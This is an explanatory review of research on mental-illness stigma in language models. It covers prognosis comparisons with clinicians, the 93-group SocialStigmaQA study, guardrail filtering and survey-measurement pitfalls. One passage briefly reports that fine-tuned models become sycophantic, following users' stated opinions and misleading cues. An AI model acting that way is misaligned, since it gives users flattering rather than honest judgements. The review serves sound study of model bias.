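| Respondents | Full recovery | Full, but problems recur | Partial recovery | Partial, and problems recur | Mean |
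|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 3.50 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 2.75 |
| Bard | 5 | 20 | 75 | 0 | 2.70 |
| Claude | 0 | 35 | 65 | 0 | 2.65 |
| Psychiatrists | 2 | 52 | 6 | 41 | 2.86 |
| Clinical psychologists | 3 | 49 | 12 | 35 | 2.81 |
| General practitioners | 3 | 56 | 5 | 36 | 2.74 |
| Mental health nurses | 9 | 61 | 4 | 26 | 2.47 |
| Public | 30 | 44 | 10 | 14 | 2.14 |

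Elyoseph and Levkovich conclude that ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard aligned with the professionals, while ChatGPT-3.5 was notably pessimistic. However, only the mean answers aligned. Psychiatrists were split between full recovery with relapses and partial recovery with relapses, and very few chose the answer in between, which ChatGPT-4 chose three times out of four. ChatGPT-4 predicted full recovery, with or without relapses, in 25% of runs, compared with 54% of psychiatrists. Because each model supplied only 20 answers, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence of agreement.

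ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard always predicted that the person would get worse without treatment, and 82% of psychiatrists predicted the same. All four models tested predicted in every run that the person would face discrimination, which is a judgement about other people's stigma.

*Assessing prognosis in depression* (2024), by Elyoseph and colleagues, repeated the design for depression with the same four models. ChatGPT-3.5 again gave the most pessimistic prognoses, while those of the other three models were close to the prognoses given by professionals and the public.

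*Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health* (Levkovich, 2025) later repeated the comparison with six vignettes and a newer survey of 1,536 Australian professionals, and found a different result. The table shows the percentage who predicted full recovery with treatment.

| Vignette | Professionals | Claude | Gemini | ChatGPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 97 | 25 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
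| Depression with suicidal thoughts | 94 | 55 | 33 | 0 | 14 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 90 | 35 | 22 | 0 | 15 |
| Social phobia | 65 | 20 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Early schizophrenia | 60 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chronic schizophrenia | 20 | 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Levkovich reports no significant differences in these forecasts, with p-values between 0.14 and 1, but that cannot be right for depression. ChatGPT-4 did not predict full recovery in any of 20 answers, which would be practically impossible if it had a 97% chance of doing so each time. The models were more pessimistic than the professionals, which contradicts the reassuring conclusion about depression from a year earlier.

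These results are dated, since ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard were retired long ago. The scoping review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* found only five studies of prognosis, including the two 2024 papers described here. Levkovich's study appears to be the latest repeat, so we don't know how current models would answer.

### When pessimism is stigma

The belief that people with schizophrenia never recover is a familiar stereotype, and many stigma studies count pessimism as stigma. In a Swedish study in Kruse and Dodell-Feder's review, 47% of nurses held that belief. Low expectations can do harm, because a clinician who expects little may offer less, and a patient who reads a pessimistic prognosis may see no reason to start treatment. Elyoseph and Levkovich raise the concern that ChatGPT-3.5 could discourage patients in this way, but they did not test it.

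Forecasts of recovery can also be checked against outcome studies. Elyoseph and Levkovich cite an analysis of 114 follow-up studies in which 11–33% of people with schizophrenia recovered completely and 22–53% recovered socially, and a meta-analysis in which about one in seven met its criteria for recovery. ChatGPT-4's 25% is closer to these figures than the psychiatrists' 54%, so a model that matches clinicians more closely may match the evidence less closely. The comparison is loose because "full recovery, but problems would probably recur" would not count as recovery under a strict definition, and many surveys do not define the word.

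Under the heading "Stigma or realism?", Kruse and Dodell-Feder point out that clinicians mostly see patients who are severely ill or who keep coming back, which makes the illness look worse than it is. Clinicians may also apply a group average to a patient whose own history suggests otherwise. Both are factual errors that can lead to discrimination without any hostility. In three of the studies they reviewed, clinicians wanted social distance or feared danger even when the vignette described well-controlled symptoms, which is hard to justify as realism.

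The model results give two further reasons to distinguish pessimism from stigma. First, ChatGPT-3.5 was the most pessimistic about recovery from schizophrenia, yet it was the least likely of the four models to predict violence, heavy drinking, drug use, poor friendships or a suicide attempt. Second, in Levkovich's results, ChatGPT-4 never predicted full recovery from either depression or schizophrenia, whereas professionals' forecasts for the two conditions differed by 37 points or more. If a model answers "partial recovery" to nearly everything, its answers reflect caution or avoidance of the ends of the scale, rather than a low opinion of people with schizophrenia in particular.

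### The 16 therapists

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore and colleagues gave the stigma vignettes only to models, so the paper does not supply the missing clinician norm. Its 16 human therapists replied instead to short messages that indicated symptoms such as delusions or suicidal thoughts. In one message, the writer is puzzled that everyone acts normally "when I know I'm actually dead", and an appropriate reply tells the person that they are probably alive. The therapists replied appropriately 93% of the time, significantly more often than any model tested.

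This is evidence about the 16 therapists' clinical skill in a crisis. It does not show how many of them would want the man who hears voices as a neighbour, since a therapist could respond well to his delusion and still not want to live next to him. The models' stigma rates can therefore be compared with the public's but not with clinicians'.

### Choosing a standard

Even with good clinician data, researchers would have to decide what score a model ought to reach. There are at least five candidates.

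The average clinician is an obvious standard for a system that would do a clinician's work, because the comparison shows whether a patient would meet more prejudice from the chatbot or from the person it replaces. But clinicians stigmatise too, and a model could meet this standard by being as prejudiced as they are. The standard also depends on which clinicians are used. GPT-4o's Chinese score of 2.20 is worse than the Portuguese average and better than the Kazakh one.

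Data on the public are better than data on clinicians, since most clinician surveys rely on volunteers and the US National Stigma Studies did not. The public may even be the right comparison for a general-purpose chatbot that people use in place of a friend. It is too lenient a standard for therapists, although perhaps by less than one would hope. Abdusalyamova and colleagues summarise studies in which mental health professionals' attitudes are sometimes more positive than the public's, sometimes no different and sometimes worse.

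Comparing a model with expert consensus tests it against what clinicians should do rather than what they actually do. Moore and colleagues found an instruction not to stigmatise in seven of the ten clinical guidelines and manuals they reviewed, but that instruction is too general for scoring answers. Experts would have to agree on which answers to each item are acceptable, and they may have no professional view on some items, such as whether a therapist should welcome a client as a son-in-law. They can also agree on answers that are too pessimistic.

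It makes more sense to ask people with the diagnosis to judge models' replies than to use their average questionnaire score as a norm. They bear the consequences of stigma and may notice condescension that a clinician misses, but many have absorbed the public's beliefs. In the Portuguese survey, professionals with a history of mental illness scored higher on the disclosure subscale than those without one (8.95 against 8.16). In the study by Michalak and colleagues, people with bipolar disorder scored higher on the Mental Illness Stigma Scale than health care providers.

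Zero stigma is the simplest standard and the easiest to defend morally, since nobody would argue that a therapist should be slightly prejudiced. Taken literally, it requires the most favourable answer to every item, including predictions for which that answer may be false. A more reasonable version requires the same answer for a person with a diagnosis and a person without one when everything relevant to the question is the same.

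A chatbot that treats patients is probably best judged against a consensus standard that clinicians and people with the diagnosis write together, with clinicians' actual scores reported beside it. The standard would define an acceptable answer, and the scores would show whether clinicians currently meet it.

### A study with the same vignettes

Existing methods make a direct comparison feasible. Researchers would use two vignettes for each of the three disorders in the US surveys, one with current symptoms and one with symptoms that treatment has controlled for two years. A seventh vignette would describe daily troubles. The vignettes would match in length, and none would name a diagnosis.

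The study would randomly select clinicians from professional registers and randomly assign each of them one vignette to read. They would answer the social distance and violence questions, then forecast recovery under three definitions: remission of symptoms, return to work, and a life the person finds satisfying. With 200 clinicians per vignette, or 1,400 in all, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between a disorder and the control would be about ±0.2 standard deviations. The total sample would be larger than those of the Portuguese and Kazakh surveys combined, but a third the size of the European survey's.

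The models would receive the same texts, questions and response options, in perhaps 20 paraphrases, with and without an instruction to act as a therapist. Researchers would record the probability of every option and report "do not know" separately. For each disorder, the result of interest is

(model's score for the disorder − model's score for daily troubles) − (clinicians' score for the disorder − clinicians' score for daily troubles)

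A positive result means the model distinguishes more sharply than clinicians do between a person with the disorder and a person with ordinary worries. Comparing the symptomatic and treated versions would show whether social-distance scores from the model or the clinicians stay high once the person no longer has symptoms.

Real cases could separate pessimism from realism. In *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, psychiatrists read baseline information on 22 patients from a clinical trial and estimated each one's chance of remission at ten weeks, from 0 to 100%. Models could make the same estimates. For both,

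bias = average predicted chance of remission − share of patients who went into remission

If a model predicts remission for 30% of patients with psychosis and 45% achieve it, its bias is −15 percentage points. A similar bias for depression would suggest that the model's predictions are cautious in general. A bias found only for psychosis would be much harder to explain without some form of stigma.

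Finally, clinicians and models would each write a reply to a message from the person in the vignette. Clinicians and people with the diagnosis would rate the replies without knowing who or what had written them. This would show whether questionnaire scores predict respectful treatment, and whether they predict it as well for models as for clinicians.

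## Where differences between conditions come from

Language models, clinicians and the public all tend to judge schizophrenia and alcohol dependence more harshly than depression. The obvious explanation is that models learned this ranking from human writing, but it could also come from fine-tuning, the severity of the cases in the vignettes, or incidental details in their wording. A study of 93 stigmatised groups covers far more conditions than the vignette experiments and gives a good idea of which kinds of group fare badly, but it is much less informative about why.

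### Ninety-three groups in 37 situations

The study's questions come from a benchmark built at IBM. Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues (2023), in *SocialStigmaQA*, wrote 37 situations in which someone asks for advice about another person. In one, a family doctor asks whether to refuse a new patient. The "base" version mentions no stigmatised group, while the "original" version adds that the patient belongs to one. The "positive" version also says that the doctor aims to treat as many people as possible, and the "doubt" version says that the doctor isn't sure what to do. Only the base version needs no group, so the number of prompts is

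37 × (93 × 3 + 1) = 10,360

For each situation, one answer counts as biased. For the doctor's question, it is "yes".

The list of groups comes from a 2018 study by the psychologist John Pachankis and colleagues. It includes old people, Jewish people, gang members, and people with psychiatric conditions, both with current symptoms and in remission. Americans had rated every group from 0 to 6 on six features that psychologists use to compare stigmas.

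Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2026), in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, asked three small chat models the questions. IBM's Granite 3.0 gave the biased answer 24.6% of the time, Mistral's 7B model 32.9% and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B 33.5%. Replies that weren't a clear yes or no counted as unbiased, so a model could lower its rate by avoiding the question. The researchers also had the models rate the groups on the six features and tested which ratings predicted the share of biased answers about each group.

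| Feature | What raters judged | Relation to biased answers |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics | How likely the stigma is to provoke disgust | Not significant |
| Concealability | How visible it is to others | Significant for models' ratings only (r = 0.55) |
| Course | How long it lasts | Fewer biased answers for lasting stigmas (r = −0.37) |
| Disruptiveness | How much it interferes with social interaction | Not significant |
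| Origin | Whether it is present at birth, accidental or deliberate | Not significant |
| Peril | How much threat or risk of contagion it poses | More biased answers for perilous stigmas (r = 0.65) |

The correlations for course and peril use people's ratings. Peril was the strongest predictor, accounting for about 42% of the variation in biased answers (0.65²). Pachankis and colleagues had also used the ratings to sort the groups into five types. The models gave biased answers 60% of the time about the "threatening" type and 11% of the time about sociodemographic groups, such as old people. People see the threatening type, which includes having a criminal record, as dangerous, easy to hide and largely the person's own doing. Prompt style did not significantly affect the differences between types.

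Gueorguieva and Caliskan report rates for the five types but not for individual diagnoses, so their results do not show how schizophrenia compares with depression. Drug use probably ranks high, because Nagireddy and colleagues found in their tests that answers were most biased for stigmas involving sex or drugs. The finding on peril also suggests that schizophrenia would fare worse than depression, since Americans are much more likely to expect violence from someone with schizophrenia.

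The finding on course, by contrast, would predict less stigma toward schizophrenia than toward depression, since people commonly think of schizophrenia as lifelong and of depression as an episode. But the finding may have little to do with illness. Race, religion and age are also lasting, and models have probably learned to treat them carefully, which could be enough to produce the correlation.

The result for concealability is harder to interpret because the models may have partly reversed the scale, which runs from 0 (easy to conceal) to 6 (impossible to conceal). All three models' ratings correlated negatively with people's. People rated a past abortion 0.11, while Granite rated it 4.52. For wheelchair use, people averaged 5.69 and the models 2.8. If the models did reverse the scale, the stigmas they rated as visible were often the hidden ones, and the correlation between their ratings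 and bias doesn't mean that visible conditions draw more bias.

### Filtering the questions

Gueorguieva and Caliskan also tested guardrail models, separate models that screen messages to a chatbot and label them safe or unsafe. If a guardrail flagged a question that had produced a biased answer, the researchers relabelled that answer "unbiased". They report that bias fell by 10.4, 1.4 and 7.8 percentage points. The last column shows the expected drop if the same number of flags had been assigned to questions at random, which is the share of questions flagged multiplied by the original bias rate.

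| Model and guardrail | Biased answers before | After | Questions flagged | Fall in points | Fall with random flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, Granite Guardian | 24.6% | 14.2% | 31.9% | 10.4 | 7.8 |
| Llama, Llama Guard | 33.5% | 32.1% | 7.6% | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Mistral, Mistral Moderation API | 32.9% | 25.1% | 23.5% | 7.8 | 7.7 |

Mistral's filter did no better than random flagging, and Llama Guard did worse. The flags rarely concerned prejudice. Llama Guard put only 44 of the 10,360 questions in its "hate" category, and it flagged "having sex for money" as a sex-related crime. When the researchers set Granite Guardian to detect social bias specifically, it flagged 0.76% of the questions and barely changed the bias rate.

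Peril, course and concealability still predicted biased answers after filtering, but the correlation with peril fell from 0.65 to 0.44, perhaps because the filters reacted to words about crime, sex and drugs. Such a filter can change how conditions rank in the published results even when the chatbot stays the same.

The test also doesn't show what fine-tuning can do, because fine-tuning changes a chatbot's weights and a guardrail only acts on the question. The researchers didn't retrain the three models, so the answers that remained after filtering were unchanged. The models had already been fine-tuned, and the researchers would have needed to test the base versions as well to find out whether this had strengthened or weakened the effect of peril.

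### Four explanations and their predictions

Suppose a model is 40 percentage points more likely to refuse to work with the man who hears voices than with the man who is depressed. At least four things could produce that gap, and several may contribute at once.

A base model learns which words tend to occur together. If its training text often mentions schizophrenia near violence and depression near therapy, it may carry those associations into its answers. Stigma scores for the two conditions should then differ even when a prompt contains only the name of the condition.

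Fine-tuning may also have covered the conditions unevenly. Mental health campaigns have made supportive language about depression familiar, and many users bring up low mood, so developers may collect far more examples of kind replies about depression than about psychosis. Safety training on violence could also make a model respond warily to anyone who hears voices giving commands. These explanations are speculative because most leading developers do not publish their fine-tuning data.

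The cases also differ in severity. In the US survey vignettes, the character with schizophrenia has been unwell for much longer and is more impaired than the one with depression. A reader with no prejudice about either diagnosis might still doubt that the character with schizophrenia could work at the time.

Finally, the wording may contain details that are not essential to the disorder, such as the cancelled plans in the alcohol vignette.

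| Explanation | In the base model | After swapping fine-tuning data | With severity matched | With the same case reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Gap usually present | Ranking stays with the base model | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Uneven fine-tuning | Little or no gap | Ranking follows the data | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Severity | Gap present if the model understands the case | Ranking stays much the same | Gap shrinks | Gap remains |
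| Vignette wording | Gap present for some wordings | Ranking stays much the same | Gap may remain | Ranking changes |

The most direct evidence is for wording, because Sankar and colleagues found schizophrenia and psychosis at opposite ends of their ranking. But wording cannot be the whole explanation, because SocialStigmaQA uses short labels instead of vignettes, and rates still range from 11% to 60% across types of group. Severity is harder to exclude, since "schizophrenia" may suggest a more serious illness than "depression" does. The benchmark has separate labels for people with current symptoms and people in remission, which allows a simple test. If a model treats people in remission from schizophrenia much like people in remission from depression, current symptoms probably account for most of the gap between the two conditions.

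### Disease stigma in four decades of news

Evidence that training text could supply the ranking has to come from text itself, independent of any chatbot. Best and Arseniev-Koehler (2023), in *The Stigma of Diseases*, analysed 4.7 million news articles published between 1980 and 2018 and measured the connotations of 106 health conditions. They used word embeddings, which give similar lists of numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. If a disease's name appears in similar contexts to words for immorality, its embedding will be close to theirs, and the distance can serve as a measure of stigma.

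Behavioural health conditions and preventable diseases had the strongest connotations of immorality and bad personality, while infectious diseases had the strongest connotations of disgust. Stigma fell sharply over the period, but only for chronic physical illnesses. The American Sociological Association's *Stigma Has Declined for Chronic Diseases but Not for Mental Illnesses* reports that judgements attached to mental illness changed little despite better treatment and powerful activism. Best and Arseniev-Koehler found no evidence that treating a condition as a medical matter was linked to less stigma. This agrees with the US surveys, where rejection did not fall as belief in biological causes spread.

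A model can learn negative associations from news text alone. In *Machine learning as a model for cultural learning*, Arseniev-Koehler and Foster (2020) trained word embeddings on *New York Times* articles and found negative cultural associations with body weight in the embeddings. Nobody had fine-tuned these embeddings to be polite or cautious, so the associations can only have come from the text and the way the algorithm processed it.

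This makes the training-text explanation plausible for mental illness as a whole, but it does not explain the difference between diagnoses. The news study found lasting stigma for "behavioural health", a category that combines addictions, eating disorders and mental illnesses, according to the sociology website The Society Pages. Depression and schizophrenia are both in that category, yet the surveys recorded a clear improvement for depression between 2006 and 2018. News coverage of depression may also have become less stigmatising, with other conditions in the category hiding the change, or public attitudes may have improved while the coverage did not. Scoring the news coverage of each diagnosis separately would settle that, and researchers could then check whether the scores predict how models rank the same diagnoses.

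News is a small part of a chatbot's training text, which also includes forums, fiction, medical articles and patients' own accounts. Schizophrenia may have quite different associations in those sources.

### Base models and their fine-tuned versions

A few developers release saved copies of a model from different points in its training, which lets researchers see when a bias appears. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examines as many as 122 such copies of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in three sizes, along with 40 copies of Pythia. As the training-text explanation predicts, social bias emerged early in the first stage of training, tracked how often words occurred together in the training text, and largely survived fine-tuning.

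Hiring decisions show a different pattern. *Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of how models assess job candidates, compares OLMo 3's base version with three later training stages. Age bias became significantly worse, by 5%, when developers fine-tuned the model on example replies. Later training on preferences and on tasks with checkable answers hardly changed it. The same first stage removed a small effect of being Black, which went from 0.020 to −0.004. One round of fine-tuning can therefore worsen one bias and reduce another. It would need to have uneven effects like these to make a model express less stigma toward depression than toward schizophrenia. The comparison covers only one model, and fine-tuning also made that model respond more to candidates' qualifications.

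Some biases seem to come mainly from fine-tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) examines how often models follow misleading cues in a prompt, such as a user's stated opinion. Most base models rarely followed such cues, while the fine-tuned ones did. This is relevant to stigma questions with a therapist role or a leading tone, but it concerns suggestibility more than associations with a group.

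If a bias appears in a fine-tuned model but not in its base model, the fine-tuning data may have taught it, or may have brought out something the base model had already learned. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) presents a way to separate these explanations, using OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, whose fine-tuned versions had different patterns of cognitive bias. On one test of whether a conclusion's believability sways a judgement about logic, OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 after its original fine-tuning, while T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50.

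The researchers then fine-tuned each base model on its own data and on the other's, three times each with different random settings. They measured 32 biases, including stereotyping and favouritism toward one's own group. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models fine-tuned on the same data, which suggests that the data was not the main cause of the difference. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

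This is good evidence that fine-tuning often brings out tendencies from earlier training. It also weakens one prediction in the table above, because a gap that appears after fine-tuning could still come from a base model that showed none. But OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as in training text, so the result doesn't show that the biases come from the text. The comparison also used each model's whole pattern of biases, which could stay similar even if one bias, such as stigma toward psychosis, changed a lot.

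For stigma itself, the closest comparison is between the masked language models that Lin and colleagues tested. The models' gender associations varied with the kind of text they were trained on. However, the researchers pooled the diagnoses, and the models also differed in other ways.

Fine-tuning may also matter. Gueorguieva and Caliskan suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias against legally protected groups may explain the low rate for sociodemographic stigmas. Peril could instead explain it, because people rate those groups as posing little danger. Granite's rate was about a quarter lower than those of the other two models, and IBM uses the SocialStigmaQA data to align its own models. If Granite 3.0 learned from those questions or similar ones, its result shows that training can lower a score on this test, but not that the model treats people better elsewhere.

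### Agreement with the public and between models

A model could rank disorders as the public does for at least four reasons. It may have learned the public's attitudes from its training text. It may have learned the ranking later, from the preferences of the human raters who help to fine-tune models, since they belong to the same public. People and models may both be responding to a vignette about a more severe illness, in which case they would agree without either having learned from the other. The model may also have seen published results of the surveys, since articles about them are online. The match is a reason to investigate the training text, but it does not show which explanation is correct.

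Agreement between models from different companies isn't decisive either, because the models didn't learn independently. Developers draw on much of the same web text, and some train their models on other models' output. *Monocultural Biases* reports correlated biases across models in hiring too, so such agreement isn't limited to psychiatric conditions. In the ranking of eight conditions, all the models were also given the same 24 vignettes, so 24 new vignettes would have added much more information about the diagnoses than a ninth model.

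Similar answers can come from different internal mechanisms. In the study of misleading cues, a probe trained to detect one bias in a model's internal activity could often also detect related biases in Qwen (0.79 on average, where 0.5 is chance) but barely could in Llama (0.55). Two models that both answer that they would not work with the man who hears voices may therefore need different corrections.

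Comparing prompt languages is more useful because the model's weights stay the same. But the English and Chinese averages that Xu and Hu published do not show whether the ranking of diagnoses changes with the language.

### Separating the causes

The swap that Itzhak and colleagues used could be adapted to stigma, with one change to isolate the effect of the training text. Researchers would continue training two copies of an open base model on the same large collection of articles, but in one copy's articles they would exchange the words "schizophrenia" and "depression" wherever they occur. The two models would then have the same architecture, size and amount of training.

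Each copy would next receive two kinds of fine-tuning, in separate runs. Both datasets would contain the same number of examples of respectful replies about mental illness, but one would concentrate on depression and the other on schizophrenia. With three random seeds, that makes 12 models. For each one, the researchers would record the probability of every answer option and calculate

gap = P(refusal, schizophrenia) − P(refusal, depression)

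Suppose these are the average gaps, in percentage points:

| Articles | Fine-tuning focused on depression | Fine-tuning focused on schizophrenia |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 | 30 |
| Names exchanged | 16 | 6 |

The effect of the text is the difference between the row averages, 35 − 11 = 24 points. The effect of fine-tuning is the difference between the column averages, 28 − 18 = 10 points. Both would underestimate the effects in a commercial chatbot, since the base model had learned the usual associations before the experiment began. Training small models from scratch on the two sets of articles would avoid this problem but cost much more.

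The test questions would control for severity and wording. Clinicians would write cases of schizophrenia and depression matched on duration, impairment at work and self-care. Each case would have a treated version and about 20 wordings, as in the proposed comparison with clinicians. If the gap falls from 40 points on the original vignettes to 15 on the matched ones, severity and other differences between the original texts account for 25 points. If the sign of the gap changes from one wording to the next, the ranking depends more on the vignettes than on the diagnoses.

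Half of the cases would name the diagnosis and half would give only the symptoms. Swapping the two names in the articles should mainly affect the cases that include a name. The symptom-only cases could show the same effect only if the model recognised the disorder from the symptoms and then applied what it had read about the name.

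## Whether the scores measure stigma

Tracing a difference in scores between diagnoses back to training text or fine-tuning is worthwhile only if the scores measure stigma. For human respondents, researchers support the claim that they do by showing that items group as theory predicts, that different measures of stigma agree, and that scores predict behaviour. Studies of language models have collected much less evidence of this kind.

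| Study | Instrument | Changes for models | Models | Conditions | Score | Comparison | Validity evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | AQ-27 | Gap for the person, no rating | 3 masked | 11 diagnoses, pooled | Female minus male word probability | 11 physical illnesses | None |
| Mina and colleagues | AQ-27 | Gap for the illness | 2 masked | Mental illnesses, pooled | Log probability of the illness name | Physical illnesses | Internal consistency |
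| Moore and colleagues | US survey vignettes | Therapist role, one worked example | 5 chat | 3 disorders | Share of unfavourable options | Daily troubles, US public | None for the stigma score |
| Sankar and colleagues | Same, plus 4 new vignettes | Reasoning before the answer | 8 chat | 7 conditions | Share of traces with a stigmatising statement | Daily troubles | Agreement between clinicians and with the judge |
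| Xu and Hu | 6 scales | New translations, some new response ranges | 2 chat | Mental illness, depression, 4 vignettes | Mean item score | English and Chinese | Two practical tasks |
| *Nature Health* study (Bucci) | Stigma scales | 51 everyday situations added | 6 | Mental and physical conditions | Scale score, gap from a healthy character | 56,612 people | Scales beside stories |
| Gueorguieva and Caliskan | SocialStigmaQA | Written for models | 3 | 93 groups | Share of biased answers | Types of group | Correlation with people's ratings of peril |
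| Huang and colleagues | Clinician attitude scale | Answers follow a patient's notes | 9 | 4 physical illnesses | Change after stigmatising language | Neutral notes | Attitudes beside treatment decisions |

None of these studies reports whether a scale's items group together in models as they do in people. Moore and colleagues checked that their models could recognise when mental health was relevant to a vignette, so misreading probably doesn't explain the harsh answers. But a model can understand a vignette without having any attitude toward the person in it. The studies that compared scores with other behaviour found at best a loose match.

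### What the willingness question measures

A person who answers "definitely unwilling" when asked about letting the man who hears voices marry into the family can picture an actual daughter or brother. A language model has no family, street or workplace, so the same answer cannot describe what it intends to do. Researchers can interpret the model's answer in at least three other ways, and each supports different conclusions.

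The model may be predicting how a person would answer. If so, refusing marriage to the man with alcohol dependence is a good prediction, since 75% of Americans refused. A high score would then show knowledge of public stigma, which is closer to perceived stigma than to personal stigma. Researchers could use such scores to judge how well a model simulates the public, provided they compared the whole spread of answers, but not as evidence that the model is prejudiced.

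The score may instead reflect an association learned from the training text. Researchers could claim this if the same association appeared with other wordings and tasks. Even then, the association might not affect what users read, because fine-tuning may suppress it in ordinary conversation.

The answer could also be a sample of the advice the model would give. People may well ask chatbots whether to rent a room to someone with a psychiatric condition, or whether to worry about a sister's new boyfriend. If a model that answers "unwilling" also advises the landlord to turn the applicant away, the score matters regardless of what produced it. SocialStigmaQA fits this reading best because its questions are requests for advice. With the survey vignettes, researchers would first have to show that the multiple-choice answers predict the advice.

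The prompt can favour one interpretation over another. Xu and Hu asked for the model's "personal opinion", Moore and colleagues gave it the role of a therapist, and Sankar and colleagues also tried asking about its willingness as an everyday person. Scores from these prompts should not be averaged together, because they are answers to different questions.

It is also unclear whether a model has one consistent position to measure. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested models with a political questionnaire. On some statements a model took the same side however the prompt was worded, while on others its answers varied as if drawn from a range of opinions. They suggest that the models fall between a single stable character and an unlimited set of roles, and that fine-tuning gives them default positions that researchers can meaningfully study.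 Stigma items may differ in the same way. All five models in the vignette experiment refused marriage to the person with alcohol dependence in every version, which looks like a default, but the question was always worded the same way.

### Accuracy and prejudice in predictions of violence

The violence question calls for a probability, so an answer to it can be right or wrong, unlike an answer to the willingness questions. Counting "likely" as stigma assumes that "likely" is the wrong answer.

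Epidemiological research broadly finds that people with schizophrenia are more likely than the general population to commit violence, that alcohol and drug misuse accounts for much of the difference, and that most people with schizophrenia are not violent. Alcohol dependence is also associated with a higher risk of violence. A model that rated violence as more likely in the schizophrenia and alcohol dependence vignettes than in the daily troubles vignette would therefore be correct. Penalising that answer would reward models for ignoring evidence, which a chatbot that helps clinicians assess risk should not do.

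The case for counting a high answer as stigma rests on the difference between relative and absolute risk. Suppose that, over some period, 2 in 100 people with ordinary worries do something violent and 8 in 100 people with a disorder do. These figures are invented, but they show the logic:

relative risk = 8 / 2 = 4

absolute risk = 8%

Although the risk is four times as high, "not very likely" is a good answer for both groups. llama3.1-405b almost always answered that the character with schizophrenia was likely to be violent, and 71% of Americans agreed. That answer would be accurate only if violence were more probable than not among people like him. The difference in risk is real, but the prediction made by both the model and the public is probably false for most of the people it describes.

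Sankar and colleagues also accept that population statistics can be appropriate in some contexts, but consider it stigmatising to apply them to an individual whose detailed description shows no sign of danger. This argument is more convincing about how to treat people than about what to believe about them. A landlord who rejects every applicant with schizophrenia penalises the peaceful majority for what a minority does, even if the landlord knows the exact risk. A forecaster, however, has good reason to start from the group's rate and adjust it for what is known about the individual. The man in this vignette has gone without treatment for months and hears voices that give him instructions, so the average risk for everyone with the diagnosis, including those in treatment, may be too low for him.

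The question also gives no time period and does not define violence, so someone who counts a drunken shove at any point in the character's life could reasonably answer "likely" for alcohol dependence. A high answer about alcohol is therefore weaker evidence of prejudice than a high answer about schizophrenia.

A better item would ask for the percentage chance of a defined act, such as an assault causing injury within 12 months. Researchers could then compare the answer with the actual rate in a group of similar people. An overestimate for only one diagnosis would be evidence of a stereotype, while an equal overestimate for everyone would suggest general caution.

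Until such data exist, studies should report answers about violence separately from answers about social contact. The ranking of disorders does not depend on combining the two, at least for human respondents. In the 2018 US survey, leaving out the violence item narrows the gap between schizophrenia and depression only from 34 points to 32.

### Option order, wording and answer format

A model may also choose an answer for reasons unrelated to its content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year. They recorded the probability of each option, shuffled the options and measured how much each model favoured the letter A:

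A-bias = P(model chooses "A") − 1 / number of options

With four options in random order, a model with no letter preference would choose A 25% of the time, which is an A-bias of zero. All the models had a substantial A-bias, which was strongest in the smaller ones and remained after fine-tuning.

Averaging each model's answers over the different orders cancels this preference. When the researchers did this, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, whatever the question. The fine-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even spread than to US census data. GPT-4's answers came closest to the census data, but they were closer to it than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

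When models are compared with people, a model that spreads its answers evenly will seem to agree most with whichever group is most divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in opinion surveys. A stigma study could therefore conclude that a model resembles one country's public more than another's only because opinion in the first country is more divided.

Census questions are a hard test because the prompt has no information about whether the model, as "it", has health insurance. A vignette contains much more information, so its content should have more influence on the answer. The daily troubles control confirms this for the stigma vignettes. A model that chose letters regardless of the text would have given the same answers about that character as about the others, and no model did this.

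A weaker preference for one option letter could still affect the scores. In Sankar and colleagues' version, option A is "definitely unwilling" for social contact and "not at all likely" for violence, so a preference for A would raise apparent stigma on the contact items and lower it on the violence items. Moore and colleagues' worked example could add to such a preference, because its correct answer was "A". At a temperature of zero, even a slight preference can determine the answer when two options are almost equally likely.

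Minor formatting changes have large effects on other bias tests. *Social Bias Evaluation for Large Language Models Requires Prompt Variations* (Hida, Kaneko and Okazaki, 2024) put 2,016 questions about gender stereotypes to 12 open models in nine formats. The formats differed only in the task instruction and in whether the option letters were capitals. The bias score runs from −100 to 100, and the researchers subtracted each model's lowest score from its highest.

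| Model | Range across formats, no examples | Range across formats, four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13b | 34.1 | 7.5 |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 14.3 | 6.8 |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 29.0 | 6.4 |
| falcon-7b-instruct | 18.7 | 20.6 |

These figures come from questions with enough information to identify the right answer. When that information was missing, the ranges were smaller (7.9 points for Llama2-13b-chat), but the ranking of the models still depended on the format. Worked examples usually made the scores steadier, though not for every model. Warnings against stereotyping did not reliably reduce bias. With four examples and questions that lacked the needed information, Llama2-13b-chat's average bias was 4.1 without a warning and between 1.0 and 5.3 with the 12 warnings that Hida and colleagues tried. Testing a single anti-stigma instruction therefore cannot show how well such instructions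 work in general.

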